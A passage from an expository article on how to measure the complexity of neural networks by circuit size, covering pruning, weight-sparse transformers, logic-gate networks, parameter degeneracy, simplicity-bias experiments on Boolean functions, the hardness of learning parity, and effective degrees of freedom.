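Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find. Suppose the whole network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't. If we remove neurons one at a time, in any order, the output must go wrong at some step. Binary search finds such a step in about 20 runs for a network of a million neurons. The neurons left just before that step form a sufficient circuit, and the neuron removed at that step is essential to it.

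The size of a quasi-minimal circuit may mean very little, though. If we start by removing one of the two half-strength copies in the oversized XOR network g, the output breaks at once, so the quasi-minimal circuit is all five neurons, including the two that never switch on.

Automated methods have a similar weakness. One by Conmy and colleagues (2023) tries removing components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal has little effect on behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problem of finding minimal ones. Suppose we add two neurons to the XOR network f that both compute ReLU(x), with outgoing weights of +1 and −1. Removing either one changes the output by x, so the method keeps both, even though removing them together would change nothing.

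These worst-case results imply that no efficient algorithm finds the smallest circuit in every network, unless P = NP, but they do not show that any particular trained network is a hard case. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems such as satisfiability. Since the local search for a sufficient circuit is NP-complete, one can translate it into satisfiability and use those tools, though the translation may be very large. The global search probably has no such translation. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easy, but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often disagree with each other and find circuits that fail on new inputs.

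### Pruning to a target loss

Researchers choose a task and a target loss, remove as much of the network as they can without exceeding the target, and count the parts that remain. This count is an upper bound on the number of parts this network needs for this task. The bound depends on the target and on what replaces the removed parts.

The table gives the smallest number of neurons that can remain in the oversized network g, with mean squared error on the four bit pairs as the loss. A removed neuron's output is fixed at either zero or its average.

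| Largest loss allowed | Removed neurons output zero | Removed neurons output their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

At a target loss of 0.3, one method gives a count of three neurons and the other gives zero, because the averages alone add up to a constant output of ½, which has a loss of 0.25. The fixed averages act as biases that aren't included in the count, so a target is informative only if it is well below the loss of the best constant guess.

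Even at zero loss, pruning g leaves three neurons, whereas f computes XOR with two. Pruning can only delete, so to get from g to f we also have to merge the two copies into one neuron of full strength.

### Training with sparse weights first

In an ordinary network nearly every weight is non-zero, so even a few neurons have many connections. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They wanted to discourage superposition by leaving each neuron only a few connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

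They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task:

1. They gave every node a switch. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the vector that runs through the model.
2. They trained the switches to minimise the task loss and the size of the circuit together, fixing each removed node at its average over the pretraining data.
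3. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer, while a coin flip has a loss of 0.69.
4. They counted edges, meaning non-zero weights between the remaining nodes, and took the geometric mean over the tasks.

At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. As a check, Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit from the model, which severely damaged performance on the task.

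Part of the gap may arise because the method removes nodes rather than individual edges. In a dense model, if 30 remaining nodes feed 30 others, all 900 edges between them count, even if most could also be removed. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another identifies its type. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the type from the second. These components have 41 edges to the rest of the model, so most of their connections are not used for the task.

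For a task on closing nested lists, the choice of what to count matters much more. A simplified diagram of the circuit has four edges. The six channels it describes have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and components that the description leaves out have another 1,217. All three numbers are correct, but readers need to know what each includes before they can compare it with edge counts for other circuits.

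The list circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

Comparing edge counts across models requires accounting for how many places the edges could have been. Choosing which million weights are non-zero takes about 4.7 million bits in a model with ten million weights and 11.4 million bits in one with a billion. Gao and colleagues found that enlarging a model while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed made it more capable and its circuits smaller. In the larger model, the position of each non-zero weight can carry more information.

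Circuit sizes can't be added across tasks either, because circuits can share weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that one weight in a weight-sparse transformer can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, although a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

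Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, and Gao and colleagues have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. To study existing dense models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the "quotation type" signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model switched quotation marks. This is preliminary evidence that the two models work alike, but the circuit size describes only the sparse model.

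### Networks made of logic gates

Another option is to train a network designed to become a Boolean circuit. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues give every neuron two inputs, a and b, through fixed, randomly chosen wires. During training, each neuron outputs a weighted average of smooth versions of all 16 Boolean functions of two bits, such as ab for AND and a + b − 2ab for XOR, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. After training, each neuron keeps only the function with the largest weight.

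The resulting circuit has as many gates as the network has neurons. The designer chose that number before training, so it does not measure what the network has learned. Simplifying the circuit removes the neurons that have become constants or copies of one input, along with those that do not affect the output. The number of gates that remain depends on training.

In the last step, these networks score each class by counting the ones in a group of output bits, which takes up to about 5k two-input gates for k bits. A later version for images reached 86.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates. This gives an upper bound on the number of gates needed for that accuracy, but not on the size of the circuit inside a conventional image classifier, which may compute a different function.

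### Redundant parameters

The copies in g are one example of parameters that inflate a count without adding to the computation. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) identifies three sources of such redundancy, and g contains all three.

- **Linearly dependent activations.** The two copies always have the same output, so changing their outgoing weights from ½ and ½ to 0.7 and 0.3 has no effect. In a larger network, suppose the outputs of 1,000 neurons span only 300 directions on the data. If they feed 1,000 further neurons, the million weights between the layers can vary in 700,000 independent ways without changing anything.
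- **Linearly dependent gradients.** Later layers may respond only to certain combinations of a layer's outputs. The final sum in g gives both copies the same weight, so raising one bias by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 cancels out as long as both neurons stay on.
- **Neurons that switch together.** If k ReLU neurons are on for exactly the same inputs, they act as one linear block with a single switch. One can mix them with any k × k matrix close to the identity and undo the mixing in the next layer. For ten such neurons, this gives 100 free directions, while rescaling each neuron separately gives only ten.

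We can correct for redundancy by counting the independent directions in which a small change to the parameters changes the function. On the unit square, f's first neuron is always on, so together with the output bias it contributes an arbitrary linear function plus a constant, which has three directions. The second neuron has four parameters but adds only three directions, because scaling up its input weights and bias while scaling down its output weight by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. So f has nine parameters but six directions. The oversized network g has 21 parameters, including zeros, but also only six directions, because the copied neurons and the neurons that are always off add none.

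This number is not a circuit size, and it matches f's six wires only by coincidence. It also depends on the data. If the data contain only the four bit pairs, the number can't exceed four, because the network then produces just four outputs.

Counting directions works less well where the loss is almost flat. The local learning coefficient λ, which Lau, Furman and colleagues developed as a measure for neural networks in 2023, instead describes how quickly the volume of low-loss parameter settings shrinks. The share of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε decreases. A direction in which the loss grows quadratically adds ½ to λ, one in which it grows with the fourth power adds ¼, and a completely flat one adds nothing. Doubling λ therefore gives an effective number of parameters, which is six for both f and g. In large networks, researchers have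 to estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones, so the estimate depends on the quality of the sampling.

Parameter decomposition is instead a search for a way to write a network's weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which are needed for any given input. One can then count components instead of neurons or edges. As with pruning, the count is an upper bound that depends on how good a decomposition the search finds. Gao and colleagues cite two such methods, by Braun and colleagues and by Bushnaq and colleagues (both 2025).

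### How to report an extracted circuit

1. Describe the task and the data, and keep some examples out of the search to test the circuit on. State whether the circuit has to work on particular inputs or on all of them.
2. Fix the loss and the target before pruning. Give the loss of the full network and of the best constant guess for comparison, and preferably the circuit size at several targets.
3. State what replaces the removed parts, and the data behind any averages.
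4. Report nodes and edges separately, and say whether edges to the rest of the network count and whether anyone removed parts by hand.
5. Merge duplicates and remove parts with no effect, then give the count before and after. Gao and colleagues warn that lumping similar nodes together can hide superposition, so the merged circuit needs testing again.
6. Repeat the search with different random seeds, and also with retrained networks if the claim is about the task and not one network. Give the smallest circuit, which is the best upper bound, and the range. For several tasks, list the individual sizes, because a geometric mean of 100 edges could come from circuits of 10 and 1,000.
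7. Remove the circuit from the full network and report how much the loss rises.

A short report for g would read: "The circuit has three neurons and nine wires, and it is exact on all four bit pairs when the removed neurons are set to zero. Merging the copies leaves two neurons and six wires."

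## Check the measure against what networks learn

A small circuit count predicts what a network will learn only if training favours functions with small circuits. Boolean functions of a few bits are well suited to checking this because one can list every output of a function, calculate its complexity in several ways, and see how often networks arrive at it.

### What random weights compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one Boolean output. The network can express almost all of the 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) functions of seven bits. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times, recorded the network's output for all 128 possible inputs each time, and counted how often each function came up.

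Some functions came up very often, whereas ten billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one made up roughly 1 per cent of the draws. Extending the formula to the rarest function gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, though the draws cover only the first ten. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made little difference.

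To measure complexity, they mainly used Lempel-Ziv compression, which cuts a string into pieces, each the shortest that has not occurred earlier. For a string of n bits,

K = log₂ n · (pieces reading forwards + pieces reading backwards)/2,

except that a constant string scores log₂ n. XOR's outputs, 0110, split into 0, 1 and 10 in both directions, so K is 2 × 3 = 6. AND's outputs, 0001, split into 0 and 001 forwards and into 1, 0 and 00 backwards, so K is 5.

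Every function with a high probability had a low K. The highest probability at each K fell roughly exponentially,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b),

where a and b are constants for the network. This is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare.

Probability also fell as a function's Boolean expression got longer. To measure length, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a standard algorithm to reduce each function to a short OR of ANDs, called a disjunctive normal form (DNF), and counted the operations in it. DNF length can differ greatly from circuit size, as these functions of seven bits show. A literal is a variable or its negation.

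| Function | Fewest two-input gates | Literals in shortest DNF | Lempel-Ziv complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| The first bit | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| AND of all bits | 6 | 7 | 17.5 |
| Parity of all bits | 6 | 448 | 91 |

A random function has a Lempel-Ziv complexity of around 140. Parity is therefore as simple as AND by circuit size, moderately complex by compression, and as complex as a seven-bit function can be by DNF length. The experiments are evidence that networks favour functions with short descriptions of certain kinds, but the experiments did not measure general circuit size.

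When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on part of a function's truth table, its error rate on the rest rose with the function's K. On truly random functions it did no better than guessing. They connect this to the random draws through a bound. Suppose a learner picks a function that fits m training examples, with chances proportional to P(f), and let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected error rate ε on new inputs satisfies

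−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1).

For 64 examples and δ = 0.05, a P(U) of 2^(−20) guarantees an error rate of at most 29 per cent. With a P(U) of 2^(−64), which coin flips would give, the bound rises to 56 per cent, which is useless.

### A proof for the perceptron

The upper limit on P(f) comes from a general argument about descriptions. Anyone who knows the network's layout can describe a function of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits, by giving its place in a list of functions sorted by probability. Frequent functions therefore have short descriptions, but the argument doesn't imply that any function is frequent.

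*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves this bias for a perceptron that returns 1 if a weighted sum of its n input bits is positive and 0 otherwise. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the number of inputs on which the perceptron returns 1 is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 2^n − 1.

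To prove this, fix the sizes of the weights and let A be the set of inputs with negative weights. If we swap 0 and 1 for the inputs in A, the sum is positive exactly when the weight sizes of the inputs set to 1 add up to more than the weight sizes in A. The number of 1s in the truth table is therefore the number of sets of inputs whose weight sizes have a larger total than those in A. If there are no ties, each of the 2^n possible sets A gives a different number, and random signs make every A equally likely.

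For seven bits, the constant function 0 thus has a probability of 1/128. The seven functions that a perceptron can compute with a single 1 in the truth table share a probability of 1/128, as do the far more numerous functions with 64 ones. Functions with few 1s or few 0s have short formulas, so the result implies some bias towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues also proved that, in very wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards unequal numbers of 0s and 1s. But that bias is not quite a bias towards small circuits, since the function that returns its first input bit needs no gates and has 64 ones.

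### Weakening the bias

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether the bias towards low K causes good generalisation by weakening it in ten-layer networks that use tanh, an S-shaped activation function. They weakened the bias by raising the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8. They then trained networks with each setting on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no training errors.

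On simple targets, the networks with large initial weights made clearly more errors on the other 64 inputs. They usually learned a function more complex than the target, while those with small initial weights usually learned a simpler one. Both groups did badly on very complex targets.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. With small initial weights, each function's probability falls like 2^(−K), which offsets this growth, so the network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. With large initial weights, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there are so many more complex functions that the network nearly always computes one of them. A negative correlation between a complexity measure and probability is therefore not enough to predict good generalisation, because the probability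 also has to fall fast enough to offset the growing number of functions.

A calculation that used only the random-weight probabilities and the fit to the training data reproduced the main trends in the trained networks. This supports the view that the bias was responsible, although large initial weights could also harm training in other ways. In ReLU networks, the scale of the weights hardly changes the bias.

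The simplicity bias isn't always useful. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to design activation functions for particular tasks, starting from either a ReLU or zero. They measured complexity as the total amount the output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples. Between (0,0) and (1,1), this total is 2 for XOR and 1 for AND.

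For image classification, the algorithm started from ReLU and arrived at a function close to GELU, which barely improved accuracy. When the same networks had to output the digit in an image as a number, new activation functions improved accuracy considerably, and the more accurate models computed more complex functions. On 16 datasets of tabular data, where ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees, new activation functions closed the gap. They could also eliminate grokking, the delayed generalisation that Liu and colleagues tracked with the LMN. A complexity measure therefore partly predicts how well an activation function matches a task.

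### Weight norm and the shortest DNF

In one simplified type of network, a measure on the weights equals a measure on the function. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) considers networks with one hidden ReLU layer whose incoming weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron's bias is 1 minus its number of positive weights. With this bias, the neuron outputs 1 if every input with weight 1 is 1 and every input with weight −1 is 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. Each neuron therefore computes one AND term of a DNF. The output layer joins the terms with OR and may negate the result.

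In this form, XOR is

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x),

where the neurons compute "x and not y" and "y and not x". The four non-zero incoming weights match the four literals in the formula. Since the sum of squares of these weights is just the number of non-zero ones, its smallest possible value for any function is the number of literals in the shortest DNF. Weight decay therefore works approximately as a penalty on DNF length.

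Mingard tested this on functions of seven bits, using an algorithm that samples networks, favoring those that fit the data well and have small weights. With weight decay, the algorithm found the shortest DNF for the parity of four of the seven bits. Accuracy on the parities of six and seven bits never rose above chance, and more training data lowered accuracy on the seven-bit parity.

The XOR function shows why more data can hurt. If we leave out the input (1,1), the shortest DNF that fits the other three is x OR y, which is wrong on (1,1). The same happens if we leave out any other input: a shorter formula fits the remaining three but is wrong on the missing one. In a parity function such as XOR, every input has the opposite output from its neighbours, the inputs one bit away. The shortest DNF saves literals by giving neighbours the same output, so the more neighbours of a missing input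 are in the training data, the more consistently the formula is wrong on that input.

The exact match between norm and DNF length depends on the network's restrictions. The restricted network cannot represent f because it doesn't allow an output weight of −2. For parity on seven bits, it needs 64 hidden neurons and 448 incoming weights, while the ordinary ReLU network that extends f needs seven neurons and 49 weights. Even in the restricted network, DNF length doesn't fully determine a function's probability. Among functions of four bits with equally long DNFs, parities came up less often than functions with only a few 1s in the truth table.

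### Why parity is hard for gradient descent

Parity on n bits needs n − 1 XOR gates, but its shortest DNF has 2^(n−1) terms. A term that left out a variable would be true on two inputs that differ only in that variable, but parity has different values on those inputs. Every term must therefore contain all n variables, so it is true on exactly one input. Parity is 1 on half of the 2^n inputs, so the DNF needs a separate term for each of those 2^(n−1) inputs.

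Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a learner designed to look for parities can easily find the right one from a number of examples proportional to n, by solving linear equations modulo 2. They also prove that gradient descent fails on every fixed parity of enough bits in a network with one hidden ReLU layer, even though such a network could represent the parity with n + 1 neurons. Earlier proofs showed only that some parity must be hard for each algorithm, which doesn't explain why the parity of all bits is hard.

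The failure comes from the size of the gradient. Write the bits as +1 and −1, and let p(x) be their product, which is the parity. With the loss that Shoshani and Shamir use, the gradient for the incoming weights w of a neuron with outgoing weight u is

−u · average of p(x)·x over all inputs, counting only those that switch the neuron on.

A neuron with random weights switches on for the inputs on one side of a plane. About half of those inputs have even parity and half have odd parity, so their positive and negative contributions to the average almost cancel. Shoshani and Shamir show that, without the factor x and the bias, the mean square of this average is below 6e^(−n/4). For n = 100 bits, its typical size is less than 0.00001. The small random noise they add to each step swamps such a small gradient, so the weights drift randomly.

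The theorem applies only to long inputs. For 1,000 neurons with initial weights of standard deviation 1 and a million steps, the parity must have more than 2,000 bits, so the theorem does not cover the seven-bit experiments. In practice, training fails on much shorter inputs.

Whether a network can learn parity can depend on its initial weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer ReLU network learns the parity of all n bits if every initial hidden weight is +1 or −1. Each neuron's weighted sum then depends only on how many bits match the signs of its weights, and this number determines the parity, up to a fixed change of sign. With on the order of n⁴ hidden neurons, one step of gradient descent on the output weights is enough. With Gaussian initial weights, the same network does no better than guessing after any polynomial number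 of steps. The function and its smallest circuit are the same in both cases, so circuit size can't account for the difference.

### Small circuits that nobody can learn efficiently

Parity can at least be learned quickly by a specialized algorithm. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can tell the outputs of the pseudorandom functions that hinder proofs of circuit lower bounds from random ones, so none can learn these functions. *Pseudorandom Functions* (Bogdanov and Rosen, 2017) quotes Alan Turing on a small program of this sort, which answered one sixteen-digit number with another. Turing said he would "defy anyone to learn from these replies" how to predict the program's answers to new numbers.

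*The Exact Complexity of Pseudorandom Functions* shows that, if pseudorandom functions exist, some can be computed with 2n + o(n) two-input gates, where o(n) is a term that grows more slowly than n. Every pseudorandom function needs at least 2n gates, minus a constant. For large n, 2n + o(n) is only about twice as many gates as parity needs.

The obstacle is the computation needed to find the circuit. By Shannon's count, there are about 2^50,000 circuits with 2,000 gates, and each example rules out about half of the remaining circuits that match the function only by chance. Roughly 50,000 examples would be enough to identify a function of that size, given unlimited time to search. Neither this argument nor Jacot's generalisation bound provides a method for finding such a circuit.

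Restricting the circuits further doesn't help much. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) recounts a proof by Naor and Reingold that depth-5 circuits of majority gates can compute pseudorandom functions if factoring certain integers is hard. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn all such circuits, even if it can choose which inputs to query. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) derives similar results for DNFs and neural networks from a different assumption.

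*Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proves the converse: for any typical class of circuits, if every efficient learner fails on some function in the class, the class contains pseudorandom functions. So once a class is rich enough for cryptography, low circuit size or depth alone can't guarantee that a function is learnable.

### Smallest overall or quickest to pay off

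Training may favour the smallest circuit that fits the data, or it may build circuits one after another, taking whichever part reduces the loss soonest. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, an online post about research from summer 2023, argues for the second account.

Suppose a task has two solutions. One combines two circuits of ten parameters each, and either circuit reduces the loss by itself. The other is a single circuit of 15 parameters that is useless until complete. If each parameter has two possible settings, finding the two ten-parameter circuits one after the other takes about 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 guesses, and finding the 15-parameter circuit takes about 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Gradient descent doesn't guess blindly, but if the difficulty of finding a circuit this way grows similarly with its size, gradient descent will find the 20-parameter solution first,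 even though it is larger.

The post describes a test of this on images that each contain a handwritten digit and a pattern with the same label. Either one is enough to classify the image, and the researchers made the two tasks about equally complex. The network learned both at similar rates, although the smallest solution would seem to need only one.

But the second circuit was not entirely redundant. In an example from the post, each circuit assigns all probability to the correct class for 90 per cent of images and equal probability to each of ten classes for the rest. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. If the two circuits fail independently, both fail on only 1 per cent of images and the combined loss is about 0.023. A search for the smallest network with a loss that low might also keep both circuits.

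The post's other experiment, on modular addition, gave mixed results. The network learned several circuits at different times, as the post predicts, but they often appeared in pairs or triples. The post acknowledges that this complicates its account, because a purely greedy search would find the circuits one by one at random times.

The random-weight experiments and Mingard's restricted networks support the smallest-circuit account. In the restricted networks, weight decay led to the exact shortest DNF for a four-bit parity. But that DNF has eight terms, each of which alone is correct on eight of the 128 inputs. A learner could add them one at a time and improve at every step, so the result fits both accounts. The sampling algorithm also searches over whole networks, not just small steps that reduce the loss, although Mingard reports similar learning curves for a greedy algorithm that changes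 one weight at a time.

Parity on many bits distinguishes the accounts better. Its circuit is a chain of XOR gates, and the parity of the first n − 1 bits agrees with the parity of all n on exactly half the inputs, so no gate before the last helps reduce the loss. An account based on how early gates become useful therefore predicts that training will miss this small circuit, as it usually does. The same account explains why training on intermediate parities made the 16-bit case learnable. The smallest-circuit account can explain the failure only by using a gate set in which parity needs a large circuit. How soon a circuit's parts become useful seems to be a better predictor of what gradient descent learns than the circuit's total size, but nobody has yet turned this into a measure that can be calculated for an arbitrary function.

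### Stored facts and readability

Even an exact circuit size would combine the procedures a network carries out with the facts it has stored, which people usually want to measure separately. Suppose a network has memorised a million unrelated facts, each a choice among a million possible answers. Each fact takes about 20 bits to store, so the whole list takes about 20 million bits. By Shannon's counting argument, most such lists need a circuit of at least about 500,000 gates, far more than multiplying two 32-bit numbers needs.

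The gate count of a language model could therefore mostly reflect how much it has memorised. Better algorithms or more training can't reduce the part of the count due to arbitrary facts, because those facts have no shorter description. One way to estimate this part is to train networks on the same task with different numbers of arbitrary facts added, and measure how quickly the count rises. In image classification, random labels are the arbitrary facts, and the networks that memorised them had the highest switching entropy in Janik and Witaszczyk's experiments.

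The number of gates active on a given input can be a useful second measure. Recalling one fact from a large table may use only a small part of a large circuit, while a long calculation may use nearly all of a much smaller one.

Size is also a poor guide to how easily people can understand a circuit. The standard circuit for multiplication has thousands of gates, but it repeats a few parts in a regular pattern, so a page of text is enough to explain it. A table of facts is larger still and even easier to read. A pseudorandom function has few gates, but studying its outputs reveals nothing useful about what it computes.

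The parity of 1,024 bits is a milder example. A chain of 1,023 XOR gates is easy to follow because each gate updates a running parity. The network that repeatedly takes absolute values has only ten neurons, but most readers will need an explanation of why it works. For measuring readability, counting the kinds of parts and the rules for connecting them may be more informative than counting gates.

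### Effective degrees of freedom

Effective degrees of freedom is a statistical measure of complexity that describes how strongly a model's predictions follow the labels in its training data. It does not involve counting gates. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Zhou and Landsittel, February 2026) applies it to small neural networks with yes-or-no outputs.

For each training example, we change the label, train again, and record how far the prediction for that example moves in the same direction, as a fraction of the label change. The sum over all n examples is the effective degrees of freedom. The total is 1 for a model that always predicts the average label, since each prediction moves by 1/n, and n for a model that memorises every label. For ordinary linear regression, the total equals the number of parameters.

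Retraining once per label is slow, so Zhou and Landsittel flip several at a time:

1. Flip a random 10 per cent of the labels, retrain the network and record all its predictions.
2. Repeat with other labels until each one has been flipped once, then repeat the whole process many times.
3. For each example, fit a straight line that relates its prediction to its label across all the runs.
4. Add up the slopes.

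They first tested networks on 200 examples with labels that were pure noise. Each network had one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons.

| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Weights and biases | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 2 | 9 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 binary | 10 | 41 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 8 continuous | 2 | 21 | 36.1 | 26.8 |
| 8 continuous | 10 | 101 | 178.4 | 116.4 |

Two binary inputs, as in XOR, have only four possible combinations, so a network can make at most four separate predictions and extra neurons add almost nothing. With eight continuous inputs, the measure exceeds the number of parameters. A nonlinear network can switch to a very different solution when a few labels change, and a parameter count doesn't capture this flexibility. The network with 101 parameters came close to memorising all 200 random labels.

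Zhou and Landsittel compared these results with an estimate based on how much worse a network fits held-out data than its training data. For the largest network in the table, with the weaker weight decay, that estimate was about 404, twice the number of examples, and it varied far more between repetitions. The two methods agreed better when the model suited the data. On records of 189 births, a network that predicted low birth weight from three well-chosen variables had 6.1 degrees of freedom by label-flipping and 5.6 by the held-out estimate. A larger network with all eight variables and weaker weight decay had 125 by label-flipping and 270 by the held-out estimate.

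Effective degrees of freedom have some properties that circuit measures often lack. Splitting or rescaling neurons in the trained network doesn't change its predictions, so it doesn't affect the estimate, and you don't have to choose a gate set. The measure also responds directly to memorisation. Its main drawback is the amount of retraining it requires, since a single estimate for 200 examples took 1,000 training runs.

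Degrees of freedom also describe a training procedure on a dataset, not the amount of computation in the resulting function. A procedure that always returned the parity function on 1,000 bits, whatever the labels, would have zero degrees of freedom, although the function needs 999 XOR gates. Nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the label of the closest stored example, has as many degrees of freedom as there are distinct training examples, even though the rule is very simple.
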